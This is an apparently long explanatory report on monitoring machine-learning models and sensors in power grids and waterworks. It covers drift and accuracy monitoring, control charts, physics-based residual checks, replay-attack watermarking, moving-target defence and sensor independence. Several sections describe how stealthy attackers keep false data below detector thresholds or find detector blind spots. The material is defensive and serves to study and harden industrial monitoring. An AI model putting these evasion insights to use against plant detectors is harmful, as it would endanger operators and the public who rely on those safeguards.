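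PJM's support staff review recent performance every day and use each model's known biases to recommend changes to the forecast. These changes often help. On 22 December, staff and dispatchers raised the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 megawatts, which was closer to the actual peak but still too low.

Experience was less helpful for 24 December. PJM's forecasts had tended to be too high over past winter holidays, and staff had changed their methods to correct for this. When demand ran below the forecast early on 23 December, the team attributed this to the holiday and expected it to continue. The final forecast for the 24th was about 2,300 megawatts lower than the preliminary one of 124,000, and demand was far above both. PJM lists the weather and the holiday as the main causes of the error, not its staff's corrections, but corrections based on past holidays were a poor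 guide to a much colder one.

Operators also adapt to detectors. After a detector raises many false alarms about one pump, staff may raise its threshold or stop responding. Complaints then fall, which looks like an improvement, but the missed-detection rate rises. A log of the model's original output and every change people make to it would separate real improvements in the model from the effects of staff adjustments.

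### Why the first symptoms rarely reveal the cause

Leest and colleagues give an example from online retail in which a sudden drop in page visits from younger customers triggers an alert with three possible explanations. A marketing campaign may have temporarily attracted older customers, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, so the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, and someone needs to repair the pipeline. In a waterworks, a drop in measured flow could similarly come from a rainy week, a closed factory or a faulty unit conversion. Leest and colleagues add that invalid data can also be a sign of deliberate poisoning.

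The cause of lost accuracy is difficult to trace because an error can enter at one point and appear at another. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 publications on monitoring models in use and found none that covered the whole system, from incoming data to the decisions people make. An engineer who monitors only the model may notice that its forecasts have worsened but not that a gateway has been sending old readings.

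Telling a fault from an attack is harder still. Bayes' rule shows how far a symptom should change an engineer's mind:

odds of attack after the symptom = odds before × P(symptom | attack) / P(symptom | fault).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone has tampered with one in 1,000 of the meters whose readings drift. If tampering and wear are equally likely to cause a drift of half a percentage point a month, the fraction on the right is 1. The chance of tampering then stays at one in 1,000, however carefully the engineer studies the curve.

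Other evidence can change the odds. Suppose the historian's values are 6% low, but a technician tests the meter and finds it accurate. That rules out wear in the meter. If this finding is 50 times as likely under an attack as under an innocent fault, the chance of an attack rises to about one in 20, although in practice nobody knows the starting odds. A software error between the meter and the historian is still more likely, but a one in 20 chance of an attack is high enough to justify calling the security team.

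Routine maintenance can destroy the evidence needed to tell whether a fault or an intruder caused a problem. A technician who sees a low reading will usually recalibrate or replace the meter, and an engineer who sees an inaccurate model will retrain it. Either step may remove the symptom but leave an intruder in the system. Recording the meter's error before adjusting it would let someone reconsider the cause if the readings began to drift again.

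## How can operators detect a failing model when correct answers come late?

Operators soon learn whether a demand forecast was right, but they may wait years to learn that a detector missed a leak. If a crew replaces every transformer that a model flags, nobody will ever learn which of them would have failed. Until correct answers arrive, operators have to judge a model by indirect signals, which are weaker evidence.

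### What each signal shows

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Signal | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | The model has lost accuracy | The "correct" answer may come from a faulty meter |
| Uncertainty | The input is unlike those the model handles well | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between models | At least one of them is wrong | Models with the same training data can share a mistake |
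| Changed predictions | The model's inputs, or the model itself, have changed | The new predictions may be right |
| Changed inputs | The plant, the weather or a sensor has changed | The model may handle the new inputs well |

A forecasting model can report its uncertainty as a range, such as one that should contain the actual demand on 90 days out of 100. A widening range is an early warning. Once the demand figures arrive, operators can also count the days when demand fell outside the range, and 20 such days in 100 instead of about 10 would suggest that the ranges are too narrow. A model's confidence is unreliable when its inputs are false, as Zhou and colleagues' tests of insulin-pump monitors showed.

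When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements is a lower limit on their combined mistakes. If they classify the same 1,000 readings and differ on 80, they have made at least 80 mistakes between them, and one of them has made at least 40. Both models can also be wrong on readings where they agree.

### Why changed data do not prove lost accuracy

A cold week changes a demand model's inputs and raises its predictions, but the model may be as accurate as ever if it learned from similar weeks. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, used hospital records to measure how changes in inputs affect accuracy. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, and its accuracy barely fell on patients from later years. When they trained a model only on patients aged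 18 to 52 and then added other age groups to the patients it assessed, accuracy dropped clearly, so an alarm would have been useful only in this second case.

Missing a real failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A monitor that checked only the weather and the calendar could not have detected the French lockdown of 2020, which more than tripled the usual forecasting model's error. Every method that works without correct answers has this limit. If the inputs have the same distribution as before and only the correct answers have changed, the model's predictions also have the same distribution, so the monitor raises alarms no more often than in normal operation.

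*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) discusses this limit in fraud detection and credit scoring, where correct answers take weeks or months to arrive. It argues that combining indirect signals can reliably reveal a decline, but that some kinds of decline will remain undetectable. Existing monitoring also covers concept drift the least. Of the 94 publications in their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found only two that monitored it.

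### Control charts and cumulative sums

Once correct answers arrive, operators can track the model's error on a control chart, a graph with limits that mark unusual values. They first measure the error's average and standard deviation (its typical spread) over a period when the model worked well. They then calculate how many standard deviations each new error is from that average. A common rule is to investigate any error more than three standard deviations away. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that is still working well will exceed this limit by chance about once every 370 readings.

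This rule catches large jumps quickly but is slow to catch a small, steady bias. A cumulative sum is faster because it adds up small errors that point the same way:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold h. The formula subtracts the allowance k at every reading to stop ordinary noise from building up. A second sum, with the sign of e(t) reversed, catches errors in the other direction.

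If k = 0.5, h = 5 and the model develops a steady bias of one standard deviation, then, ignoring noise, each reading adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the sum reaches 5 at the tenth reading. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, a reading triggers an alarm only when noise adds the other two standard deviations, which takes about 44 readings on average. The next table gives the average number of readings before an alarm when there is noise. Most of the figures come from an open textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, and those for a bias of 0.25 come from the statistics software maker JMP.

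| Steady bias, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The simple limit detects very large errors slightly faster, so engineers often use both. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the bias the engineer most wants to catch. A smaller k suits smaller biases but makes the chart slower to react to large ones.

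The textbook also works through 15 simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5. Their true average is 50 for the first seven readings and about 56.6 afterwards. None of them passes the upper limit of 65, but the cumulative sum raises an alarm at the twelfth. An engineer can estimate when the trouble began by counting back to the last time the sum was zero. In this example, the estimate is the second reading, but the change actually came at the eighth. Anyone using the chart to decide which training data to discard could therefore discard good data.

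After a repair or retraining, engineers can start both sums at h/2 instead of zero to detect a failed fix sooner. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the average delay in detecting a bias of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but raises the false alarm rate from one every 465 readings to one every 430.

### Small biases and moving baselines

A bias smaller than k can go unnoticed for a long time. Without noise, a bias of 0.25 would never raise the sum above zero, because the formula subtracts more than the bias adds. Noise eventually pushes the sum over the threshold, but this takes 139 readings on average, or about four and a half months for a model that operators score once a day.

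The flow meter in the previous section shows how retraining can keep a bias below k. Each month the meter under-reads by another 0.5 litres per second. Suppose the daily difference between the model's prediction and the reading also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 2 litres per second. In litres per second, k is 1 and h is 10. If nobody retrains the model, the average difference is 0.5 in the first month, 1.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Ignoring noise, the sum starts to grow in the third month, by 0.5 a day, and reaches 10 after 20 days. If engineers retrain the model every month, the difference stays at 0.5 and the sum stays at zero.

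A fixed reference period prevents this. Engineers choose a period soon after the meter was calibrated, train a model only on data from that period, and keep comparing new readings with its predictions. However, a new pump or housing estate will also set off the alarm. Engineers could run a fixed and an adaptive baseline together, and replace the fixed one only after an independent measurement confirms that the change is real.

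Operators still need independent measurements, because a chart can only show that the model and the meter disagree. A technician with a portable flow meter can find out which is wrong. If the portable meter is accurate to within 1 litre per second, a check after three months should reveal the error of 1.5 litres per second. Such checks are too rare to catch sudden faults, but they limit how long a slow one can go unnoticed.

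Adapting a model too readily causes problems even when every sensor works. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run models, mostly in banking and online retail. One team said that temporary events had entered its training data. The retrained model adapted to a pattern that then disappeared, and its performance fell.

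### Tests for changed inputs

A distribution test compares recent inputs with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, calculates the share of each set that lies below each possible value and finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of last winter's tank levels were below 500 millimetres but only 45% of this week's are, the gap at 500 millimetres is 0.15. The test then estimates how often chance would produce a gap as large as the largest one found.

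Engineers must choose how long a window of recent data to compare. Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, explain that a short window overreacts to noise and a long one delays detection. A long window can also make trivial changes look important. At one reading a minute, two months of data contains about 90,000 readings. If the readings are independent, their average has a typical error of 1/300 of a standard deviation, so a shift of 1/100 of a standard deviation would stand out clearly. A shift that small would rarely affect a model's accuracy, so engineers should also set a minimum size for changes worth investigating.

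Plant data also violate the tests' assumptions. A tank's level at noon is close to its level a minute earlier, so 1,000 readings contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones, and a test that ignores this will raise too many alarms. July data will always differ from January data, so the reference set should come from the same time of year as the data being tested.

### Detecting lost accuracy without the answers

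Nguyen and colleagues designed their method, D3M, to ignore harmless changes. It measures disagreement within a single neural network. The network's last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of one fixed output, which allows the software to draw many slightly different sets of answers. These tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on inputs that the training data did not cover well. The method has three steps:

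1. Developers train the network on labelled data in the usual way, but with this special last layer.
2. They take many batches of ordinary inputs, without labels. For each batch, the software draws several sets of answers, compares each set with the network's usual answers, and stores the largest share of differences.
3. In use, the software repeats the calculation on new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 95% of the stored values.

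Suppose 95% of the stored values are below 12%. The software raises an alarm if one set of answers for a batch of 50 new readings differs from the usual answers on nine readings, or 18%.

The researchers compared D3M with seven other methods on three public datasets where they knew accuracy had fallen: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer collection of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often five of the eight methods detected the fall from 50 inputs.

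| Method | What it compares | Heart records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | New predictions with old ones | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| CTST | New inputs with old ones | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | Several separately trained models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | Models trained to disagree on new inputs | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Varied answers from one network | 69% | 74% | 99% |

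All the methods had a false-alarm target of 10%, so a detection rate of 4% is no better than raising alarms at random. CTST did best on the heart records but was useless on the photographs, where the change was subtle. Only Detectron and D3M caught more than two-thirds of cases on all three datasets.

Detectron did better than D3M on two of them, but it needs the original training data and must train more models during monitoring. D3M needs neither, so it could run on a small device inside a plant. However, its results were less steady. On the heart records they varied widely between ten repeated runs, and D3M caught fewer cases with 20 inputs (25%) than with 10 (38%). At a false-alarm rate of 10%, one check a day would also produce about 36 false alarms a year.

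D3M works only for neural networks that sort inputs into categories, and developers have to build it in from the start. It therefore doesn't work with most of ERCOT's forecasting models, which use decision trees. None of the test data came from a plant, so the detection rates may not hold in one.

Tziouvaras and colleagues tested two label-free methods on data more like plant readings. They trained a model to recognise ten outdoor positions from the strength of radio signals, then gave it 30 new batches of measurements. Ten of the batches included signals from positions the model had never learned.

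One method, CFPT, treats the model's most confident answers as correct. It trains a second model on the original data, continues the training with those answers, and compares the F1 scores from the two stages. TabAutoDrift trains a network to find patterns in the new batch without labels, then checks how this training affects the network's score on the original task. Both methods raise an alarm when the difference in scores is large.

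| Method | Changed batches caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 | 0 |
| CFPT | 8 | 0 |
| DDM, an older drift detector | 7 | 3 |
| Cumulative sum | 7 | 5 |
| ADWIN, which adjusts its own window | 6 | 4 |

The cumulative sum did poorly here partly because it had to work on the inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works on measured errors. The test was also so small that a method with a true false-alarm rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in its 20 batches. On a second dataset, of faults in wireless links, CFPT made no mistakes, but TabAutoDrift only matched the cumulative sum, and that test had just eight batches. In both datasets, the researchers created drift by adding categories the model had never learned, which is very different from a sensor that slowly goes out of calibration.

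### Shadow models and scheduled checks

In staged retraining, the new version runs alongside the old one as a shadow model, which receives the same inputs but produces output that nobody acts on. An old version can also serve as a shadow model, to reveal slow changes. After a year with the faulty flow meter, a version frozen at the start would predict 100 litres per second and the retrained model about 94. A shadow model that uses different sensors is better still, because one faulty meter cannot distort both predictions.

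Acting on a model's advice can hide its mistakes. One team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups avoids this by not acting on the model's predictions for a share of its traffic. Regulation or the risk of losses prevented other teams from doing the same. A utility cannot leave a suspect transformer in service just to see whether it fails, but after a crew removes it, a workshop can open it and record whether it was worn.

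Operators can use scheduled checks against trusted data to test whether a model still runs as it did before and whether it still suits the plant. If engineers run the model every night on the same stored inputs, its outputs should not change. A difference would point to an altered file, a software update or a defective processor. Testing whether the model still suits the plant requires new examples with known answers. A water company could open a hydrant to imitate a burst pipe and see whether the leak detector raises an alarm.

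Such tests build up evidence slowly. A detector that misses 10% of leaks would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time, so 30 successes are fairly good evidence that it misses fewer than 10%. At one test a month, 30 tests take two and a half years. Planned leaks may also be easier to detect than real ones, which can start small and grow slowly.

### The burden of false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks one reading a minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them:

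60 × 24 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year.

That is about ten false alarms a week. If the monitor also catches five real faults a year, only about one alarm in 106 would be real. With 50 such monitors, staff would face 72 false alarms a day.

The cumulative sum has the same problem if engineers keep the usual settings. Those settings give one false alarm every 465 readings, which is less than one a year for daily readings but about 1,130 a year for readings taken every minute. Averaging the readings over each hour would reduce that to 19. Engineers can also raise the threshold, h. By a standard approximation, doubling it from 5 to 10 cuts the false alarms on minute-by-minute readings to about seven a year, while the average delay in detecting a bias of one standard deviation rises only from about 10 minutes to 20. These figures assume that each reading's noise is independent of the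 last. In a real plant it often isn't, so engineers should set the threshold using the plant's own records.

Operators can also require two signals at once. A team in the focus groups treats a shift as important only when several signals move together, such as a rise in missing values and a change in predictions. If two independent monitors each raise a false alarm in 0.1% of minutes, both will do so in the same minute about once every two years. But if each independently catches 80% of faults, only 64% of faults will set off both. Combining two monitors that read the same sensor removes fewer false alarms, because they are not independent.

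### What happens in practice

There is little published evidence that monitoring works. Of the 94 publications in Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review, 78 presented a method or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine did so in live use. Most of the unevaluated claims came from the websites of companies selling monitoring tools. Only one publication dealt with models on devices at the edge of a network, where much plant equipment sits. Researchers had tested monitoring in sectors including manufacturing and telecommunications, but the review lists no tests in energy or water.

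Naveed and colleagues' 2025 review of 136 studies found that engineers often track changes in inputs and predictions instead of accuracy when they lack correct answers. It also found that researchers often overlook the problems of people who run models, and that few monitoring tools are both automated and easy to customise.

Leest and colleagues heard much the same in their focus groups. Predictions were the main signal teams watched, in six of the seven sessions. Damaged or missing data were the most common kind of failure, also in six. One team discovered only after a few months that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent about two weeks tracing a fault to a changed setting in its data-collection software. The team had recorded the change, but nothing linked that record to the alarm. Some teams still relied on people noticing odd results, and one participant said,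 "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." The sessions included one industrial technology company but no utility, and the researchers did not check the accounts against alarm logs.

Responsibility was often split among data engineers, who checked the stored data, machine-learning engineers, who watched the predictions, and business analysts, who watched the final decisions. An alarm in one team's area could come from a fault in another's. The 2026 review found the same difficulty more widely. The problems its sources mentioned most were tracing a fault through connected parts (31 publications) and unclear responsibilities or missing skills (30), while only 15 mentioned late or missing correct answers. People still do most of the investigating, although software now does most of the detecting and alerting.

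In a plant, an alarm may reach someone who has no authority over the model and not the vendor who controls it. Operators can decide in advance who investigates each alarm and how soon. A slow rise in forecast error can wait until morning for the forecasting engineer. But if a detector that protects a chlorine tank fails at night, the operator on shift needs permission to stop relying on the detector immediately.

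## Can physical laws and independent sensors expose false data?

Water cannot appear or vanish inside a tank, so an operator can check a level sensor against the flow meters without any training data. Suppose a tank has a base of 4 square metres, and 10 cubic metres of water an hour flow in while 8 flow out. The level should rise by

(10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5 metres an hour.

If the sensor shows a rise of only 0.3 metres an hour, the residual is 0.2 metres an hour, which is too large to be ordinary meter error. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, their combined error would be at most 0.18 cubic metres an hour, which would change the expected rise by only 0.045 metres an hour.

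The residual amounts to 0.8 cubic metres of missing water an hour. The tank may be leaking, a flow meter may be wrong, or someone may have altered the level reading. Measurements from a second tank can help narrow down the cause. Suppose the outflow runs into a tank that has a base of 2 square metres and releases 6 cubic metres an hour. If the outflow meter is right, the level in the second tank should rise by 1 metre an hour. If the true outflow is 8.8 cubic metres an hour, which would account for the missing water, the level should rise by 1.4 metres an hour.

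### Physical models of a plant

Physics-based detectors apply this check to many sensors at once. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) used the tank equation to predict a tank's level one second ahead on the SWaT testbed. The tank's valve and pump are either on or off, so the software could infer the flows from the PLC's commands and check those commands as well as the sensor readings. If the PLC commands the inlet valve to open and the level doesn't rise, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the PLC.

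Few processes have such a simple equation. The acidity of the water responds to chemical dosing irregularly and after a delay, so the researchers had to estimate a model of it from recorded data. Such a model can fail in the same ways as any other trained model. An equation from first principles avoids corrupted training data, but its constants can go out of date, for instance when a worn pump moves less water than it used to. As with the grid's bad-data test, false readings that all fit the equations leave no residual.

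### Design rules, recovered logic and digital twins

Engineers can also base checks on the plant's design. For example, if a pump is running and its valve is open, a rule might require the flow meter to show a flow within a few seconds. Readings that look normal individually can still break such a rule.

In *Ti-iLSTM*, Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026) used simple process rules to label the SWaT data, then trained a small LSTM network to recognise violations from ten signals over ten time steps. The network reached an F1 score of about 0.98. Because the rules supplied the labels, this score measures how well the network reproduces the rules, not how many of SWaT's recorded attacks it catches. The network's main advantage is that it is small enough to run on PLC-class hardware, while most of the detectors the researchers reviewed need a server.

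The obvious source of such rules is the PLC's own program, but vendors sometimes withhold it even from the plant's operator. Zhou and colleagues' method, SRLR, works out the controller's logic from its recorded inputs and outputs. A neural network proposes a formula, the software calculates the commands that formula would have produced, and the difference from the real commands guides the next proposal. In the most favourable test, SRLR recovered the logic 39% more accurately than earlier methods. An engineer can read the resulting formula and see which rule a suspicious command broke. The method doesn't suit controllers with dozens of conditional branches.

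SRLR assumes that the sensor readings are true, so it complements a physical check. If a false level reading makes the PLC start a pump, the PLC has followed its normal logic and SRLR detects nothing, but the tank equation may reveal the false reading. If someone has changed the PLC's program so that it opens a valve at the wrong time, the water rises as physics predicts, and only the recovered logic reveals the problem.

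A digital twin is a detailed simulation that runs alongside the plant and shows what its sensors should be reading. Operators can also use it to rehearse a response without disturbing the real equipment. Zografopoulos and colleagues say its main difficulties are accuracy, delay and its own security. Delay alone can cause false alarms. In the first tank above, a twin running six minutes late would differ from an accurate sensor by 5 centimetres. An intruder who took over the twin could make false readings look right or true ones look wrong.

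According to the same report, detectors tested only in idealised grid simulations often fail when exposed to real measurement noise, communication delays and protective equipment. Tests that connect real devices to the simulation better predict how a detector will perform in use.

### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

Urbina and colleagues first tested their detector against several simple attacks on SWaT, and it caught them all. They argued that this proved little, because an attacker who knew the model and the alarm threshold could stay just below the threshold. The detection rate against such an attacker is zero by definition, wherever the threshold is set.

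They therefore measured how far an undetected attacker could push the process in a given time, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. A lower threshold limits the damage but raises more false alarms. The better of two detectors allows less damage for the same number of false alarms.

By this measure, cumulative sums did better than tests that check each residual separately, because they also count errors too small to trigger an alarm on their own. In one SWaT tank, the high-level mark is at 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so a false reading has to be at least 0.3 metres too low to cause an overflow. The researchers tried 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The single-residual test prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms, while the cumulative sum prevented one at a setting that gave a false alarm every 170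 minutes.

That is still more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank. The researchers also estimated this rate from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms at that setting. The advantage of cumulative sums is more certain than the exact rate, because they also performed better on data from a real water utility and in a simulated power grid.

The quality of the physical model also mattered. In the stage that controls acidity, a pH below 5 can damage the filter membranes and pipes. An undetected attacker could push the pH that low in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, but needed more than five minutes when it used the best nonlinear one. No model could prevent this indefinitely, so the better ones only gave the operators more time.

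The US utility had more than 100 PLCs. The researchers could not attack a working plant, so they used recorded network traffic to calculate how large a false value could go unnoticed. False values had to be smaller to go unnoticed when the model predicted a signal from both its past values and a closely related signal. This holds only if the attacker controls just one of the two signals.

In the grid simulation, models that took account of control commands limited the damage about ten times better than models that used past readings alone. A controller that corrected for accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 hertz after tampering with the equipment that carries out its commands, although the frequency could still swing widely at first. This correction gave no lasting protection against a false sensor reading, because the controller steers towards the false value.

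Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that physical checks fail against an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator. Such an attacker can make the readings match the expected behaviour perfectly while the plant moves into an unsafe state.

### Physical watermarking

In a replay attack, an intruder sends the control room old recordings in place of live readings. The attack is hard to detect if it covers every sensor, because the old readings obey the laws of physics and resemble the training data. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues note in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, relied partly on replay to hide what it was doing.

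In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence called physical watermarking, in which the controller adds small, secret, random changes to its commands and checks that the readings respond. If it raises the inflow to the first tank by 0.4 cubic metres an hour for 15 minutes, the level should end up 25 millimetres higher than it otherwise would. A recording from last week shows the plant's response to last week's changes, so it will not match the current ones. Noise may hide the response to any one change, but the evidence builds up over many changes. Cryptographers use a similar method to check that a reply is new, by requiring it to contain a fresh random number.

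The watermark makes control less steady. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) treats the watermark as a disturbance to the plant and derives a limit on how much it can change the plant's output. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks and scored control by combining the errors in water level with the effort of the pumps, so a higher score is worse. In their example of a replay attack, the watermark raised this score by 30%, with the probability of a false alarm set at 5%. This doesn't mean that the plant would cost 30% more to run.

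A larger watermark is easier to detect in the readings but disturbs the plant more. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to decide how much performance loss is acceptable and then choose the watermark that gives the best chance of detection within that limit. The watermark must also never push the plant outside its normal operating range. Plants with on/off pumps may have little room for a watermark, since rapid switching can damage the pumps.

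Watermarking works only if at least some of the commands are hidden from the intruder, for example by encryption, and the random changes are impossible to predict. Even then, the check may miss an attack that adds a false amount to live readings instead of replacing them, because the readings still contain the plant's response to the watermark.

### Moving-target defence

Moving-target defence changes the plant so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. On a power grid, devices attached to the lines can alter the lines' reactance, which affects how power divides among them.

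Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) report in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* that random changes to line reactance aren't enough to expose false data. They simulated a grid with four buses and four lines, and changed the reactance of one line at a time by 20%. They tested each change against two sets of false readings that were undetectable before it.

| Line altered | First set of false readings | Second set of false readings | Rise in generation cost |
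|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposed | Missed | 1.1% |
| 2 | Exposed | Missed | 0.8% |
| 3 | Missed | Exposed | 0.1% |
| 4 | Missed | Exposed | 0.3% |

(The cost for line 2 comes from the generators' listed output because the printed total contains a misprint.) No single change exposed both sets, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which set to expect. Larger changes generally expose more false readings but move the grid further from its cheapest settings.

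Lakshminarayana and Yau compare this cost to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not an attack happens. They estimate that an attacker would need a few hours to learn a grid's new settings, so changing them about once an hour might be enough.

Few real grids could rule out every set of false readings based on outdated knowledge of the grid. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this requires at least twice as many lines, and twice as many meters, as there are unknowns in the grid's state. The 300-bus test grid in the 2009 study of false data injection has 299 unknowns, so it would need 598 lines, but it has 411. Most operators would therefore have to accept partial protection and choose the changes that expose the most false readings.

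Operators can avoid the cost of frequent changes by altering the lines only after a trained detector raises an alarm. Genuine readings will still fit the equations after the change, while the residual test is likely to flag false ones. This also cuts false alarms, but it doesn't help if the detector misses the attack.

Other versions don't alter lines. An operator can keep changing which sensors it uses for state estimation, so that an intruder doesn't know which readings matter. In microgrids, where changing the reactance has less effect, researchers have adjusted the settings of power converters instead. Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching an extra device that responds to the plant's state in a secret, constantly changing way. In their simulation, an attacker was easy to detect unless they knew the secret, in which case they went unnoticed. The device would need its own sensors,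 and the researchers had not yet built it.

### Which sensors to verify first

Operators of a plant with hundreds of sensors can't check them all by hand. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which ones to check. They used 2,205 recorded cycles from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Trained models used the readings to judge the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (which stores fluid under pressure). A separate detector checked whether the channels agreed with one another.

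In an ordinary test, the detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, with false alarms on about 3% of normal cycles. The researchers then considered an attacker who controls one to four channels and wants to change the model's verdict on a particular part. For 64.7% of the combinations of part and channels they examined, the detector was blind "to first order", meaning that some very small change to those channels would shift the verdict while barely changing the detector's output.

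The detector was blind so often because it reduced 85 measurements, five from each channel, to eight numbers, and many combinations of changes to the measurements leave all eight the same. A version that kept all 85 measurements had no such blind spots, although it could still respond weakly to some changes.

The two percentages measure different things. The first is for one channel at a time, while most of the combinations behind the second involve three or four. Also, even if tiny changes escape detection, a change large enough to matter might not. The researchers therefore tested possible failures directly, and counted one only if the verdict went from correct to falsely reassuring and no alarm was raised.

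To decide where to look, they calculated a visibility score for each combination. The score is the least evidence that a change would give the detector for a given amount of harm to the model's verdict. A low score means that a harmful change would be hard to detect. The score depends on the decision as well as the sensors. For the same pair of sensors, one for temperature and one for vibration, it was about 450 times lower for the accumulator than for the cooler.

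The next table shows the median number of confirmed failures that each way of choosing found on data held back for the test.

| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Greatest effect on the model's verdict | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Lowest visibility score | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

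The score was most useful when there was time for only a few checks. By 100 checks, even random order had found nearly as many failures. Random order was a little unlucky to find none in its first ten checks, because 94 of the 680 test cases were failures and ten random checks should find one or two on average.

The simpler ranking in the third row did about as well. It ignores the detector and uses only the gradient, which is how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in the readings. This ranking could be enough for a plant that only wants a list of sensors to inspect. The visibility score also shows where the detector is weak, which helps engineers decide where to add a sensor. Chebolu and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability of failure, because it was only weakly related to the harm done across all operating conditions. They also didn't test attacks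 that change over time or that take physical limits into account.

### What makes a sensor independent

A second sensor is useful only if whatever makes the first one wrong is unlikely to make it wrong too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two level sensors is wrong for one hour in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once for only one hour in a million. If just 5% of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects both, they will be wrong together for at least one hour in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

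A shared power supply is one such cause. If it fails, both sensors may stop updating, and the last values on the screen will still agree. Separate supplies prevent this if they don't share a fuse or backup battery.

The readings also need separate routes to the operator. If two sensors connect to the same PLC, an intruder in that PLC can control both readings. A gauge with its own cable to the control room or a dial that a worker reads on site is safer. The detector should also receive the second reading directly rather than through the historian, where an intruder could alter both values.

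Two otherwise independent sensors will agree on the wrong value if a technician calibrates both against the same faulty instrument. Adjusting one sensor to match the other is worse, because it removes the difference that an operator needs to see. Calibrating the sensors against separate reference instruments and on different dates reduces the risk.

Sensors from one supplier may share a design fault or receive the same corrupted update. Buying from two companies helps only if their products have different internal parts. Zografopoulos and colleagues point to security flaws that affected widely used solar inverters from several vendors. They also report that inventories of software components, which could reveal shared parts, still work less well than their supporters promised.

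Some shared causes of sensor error are easy to overlook. Phasor measurement units, which measure the timing of voltage waves across a grid, can provide an independent check on state estimation. But they rely on satellite clocks, and researchers have shown in experiments with real hardware that false timing signals can corrupt their measurements. Two sensors in the same spot can also share an error, for example if foam on the water distorts both readings.

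Full separation is expensive, but a plant may not need to duplicate every sensor. Chebolu and colleagues also studied crop-yield forecasts based on five sources of data. Their detector had harmful blind spots for 6 of the 31 possible combinations of sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced these to two, and a further check on the area planted removed both. A waterworks is far more complicated, so it would probably need more than two extra checks.

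## What keeps the process safe when the model is wrong?

Independent sensors can reveal a false reading, but they don't stop a pump. Preventing a wrong output from causing harm requires other protections that don't rely on the model. Engineers usually combine several of them, an approach known as layered protection.

### Four layers around a reservoir

Suppose a learned controller fills a town's reservoir by running the pumps when electricity is cheapest. Four layers of protection might keep a bad decision from causing a flood.

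| Layer | At the reservoir | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | The PLC never runs a pump above 80% of full speed | A permitted speed that lasts too long |
| Runtime assurance | A simple rule takes over the pumps when the level gets too high | A false level reading |
| Safety shutdown | A separate float switch cuts power to the pumps | A stuck switch, or one that a technician has bypassed |
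| Mechanical protection | An overflow pipe carries excess water away | A blockage, or more water than the pipe can carry |

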